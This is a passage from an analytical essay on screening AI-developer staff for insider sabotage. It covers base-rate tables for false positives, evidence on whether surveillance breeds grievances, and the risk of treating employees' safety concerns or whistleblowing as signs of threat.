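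The 80% is probably too high. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of exfiltrating data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The table shows how the result changes with the quality of the screen and the group it covers.

| Who the company screens | Future saboteurs | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a saboteur |
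|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff | 2 | 1.6 | 250 | 0.6% |
| All staff, with a screen that catches only 40% | 2 | 0.8 | 250 | 0.3% |
| All staff, with a screen that wrongly flags only 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 50 | 3% |
| 100 people the company has just dismissed | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 14% |

Half of the people flagged by the screen of all staff would be saboteurs only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 3,000 innocent people. No method of predicting sabotage is known to be nearly that accurate.

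Knowing about motives helps most in the last row. Sabotage is more common among the small group of people who have experienced a trigger event such as dismissal, so the same screen is about 20 times as informative for them. Even then, about six out of seven flagged people are innocent. The number of saboteurs in that row is also an assumption, since nobody knows what share of dismissed staff attack. The row leaves out people like Tian, whom ByteDance had neither punished nor dismissed when the sabotage began.

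The right response to a flag therefore depends on how much it would harm an innocent person. An offer of help from a manager, or a closer look at changes to an important training run, does little harm to the 250, but suspending them or searching their private messages could do a lot of harm.

### Whether surveillance creates the grievance it looks for

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon have argued for a decade that heavy monitoring can increase the threat it is meant to reduce. They argue that employees who feel watched conclude that the company distrusts them and become less loyal, and a few become angry enough to do harm. Managers then see more misconduct and add more monitoring. CERT's 2008 model has much the same loop, in which punishment can provoke more misconduct than it deters, but monitoring can also provoke employees who have done nothing wrong.

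Investigating innocent people could cancel the benefit of screening even if it rarely turned them into saboteurs. In the screening example, suppose that investigating a flagged saboteur always stops him, so the screen prevents 1.6 attacks. If investigation also turned one in 150 of the innocent people flagged into saboteurs, it would cause about 1.7 attacks and leave the company slightly worse off.

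In the 2016 report, Moore and colleagues call rules, monitoring and punishment "negative incentives". They accept that these are necessary but want companies to add positive ones, such as fair pay, flexible work and supportive managers. They offer three kinds of evidence.

The researchers first rated three insider cases on how engaged the insider was in their job, how connected they were to colleagues, and how well the organisation supported them. Support was poor in all three cases, engagement in two and connection in one. Some of the insiders got on well with their colleagues while betraying their employer. The researchers acknowledge that three cases are far too few to generalise from.

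They then asked one person working on insider threats at each of 23 organisations to estimate how supported staff felt and how often staff misused computer systems. A one-point rise in support went with a fall of about 1.04 points in misuse (95% interval 0.41 to 2.71). A one-point rise in fairness went with a fall of 0.35 points (0.12 to 0.78).

The sample shows these associations, but there are several reasons for caution. Only 22% of the respondents answered every question, so the researchers estimated the missing answers. Each respondent rated both the support and the misbehaviour, and someone who dislikes the company may give bad marks for both. Theft by staff could also be a cause of poor support, if it leads managers to treat everyone more harshly. The respondents came from one professional group, and the researchers don't claim that the result applies to other organisations.

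The third piece of evidence is the simulation, in which the number of attacks over 20 years fell by half when satisfied staff became dissatisfied half as fast and dissatisfied staff recovered 50% faster. But the model assumes that attackers come from the dissatisfied staff, so reducing dissatisfaction was bound to reduce attacks. It also leaves out any effect of monitoring on staff. The simulation therefore illustrates the case for good management but doesn't test the claim that monitoring backfires.

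A later article from the same research programme, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, makes that claim more directly. It points to psychological reactance, the tendency to resist restrictions on one's freedom. It also cites a follow-up survey in which people who run insider-risk programmes worried that relying too much on control would damage trust, productivity and staff retention. Their worry deserves some weight because they had professional reasons to defend monitoring, but the survey recorded practitioners' fears and did not count attacks.

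The article also cites evidence that controls can reinforce a good relationship with staff if the company applies them consistently and explains them clearly. It suggests pairing monitoring with more freedom in how people do their jobs, and punishment with a confidential way to complain. Both pairings seem sensible and cost little compared with a lost training run.

The surveillance objection is plausible but unproven, and it is much stronger against watching people than against watching systems. An engineer may barely notice a log that records everyone who touches the model weights, including the chief executive, but is more likely to resent software that reads his messages for signs of anger. System logs also catch people who feel no anger, so a developer would lose fairly little by relying on them first.

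### Dissent about AI safety

Screening employees for their attitudes is especially risky at AI developers, where many staff openly worry about what they are building. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, two of whom will become saboteurs, and that 500 employees, including one of the two, think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Flagging that belief would put 499 harmless people under suspicion, including much of the safety team, and would miss the other saboteur.

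This mistake is easier to make at the stricter security levels. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend correlating staff's travel, unusual meetings and the content of their communications, and reviewing their publications when these might touch on sensitive work. A researcher preparing a lawful complaint to a regulator might meet unfamiliar people, collect documents and write anxious messages, and a monitoring system could mistake her for a spy. The same benchmarks require protection for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards, so a developer at level 4 has to monitor staff for spying while protecting whistleblowers, and the security team can't be the only judge of whether someone is a spy or a whistleblower.

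Treating critics as threats would also drive some of them to the press, and it can create grievances. OpenAI's exit agreements once put departing employees' vested shares at risk if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. This gave people who were leaving, some of them over safety, a new grievance. OpenAI dropped the terms and apologised after they became public in May 2024.

A workable rule is to open an investigation only because of something a person has done, such as copying weights without a reason, altering a colleague's computing job or collecting executives' home addresses. Opinions about AI, however alarming, would not be enough. Someone outside the management chain that the employee has criticised should approve the investigation, and investigators should have to look for innocent explanations as well as guilty ones. This rule would miss an attacker who gives no sign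 before he acts, but screening for opinions would also miss him if he kept his views to himself.
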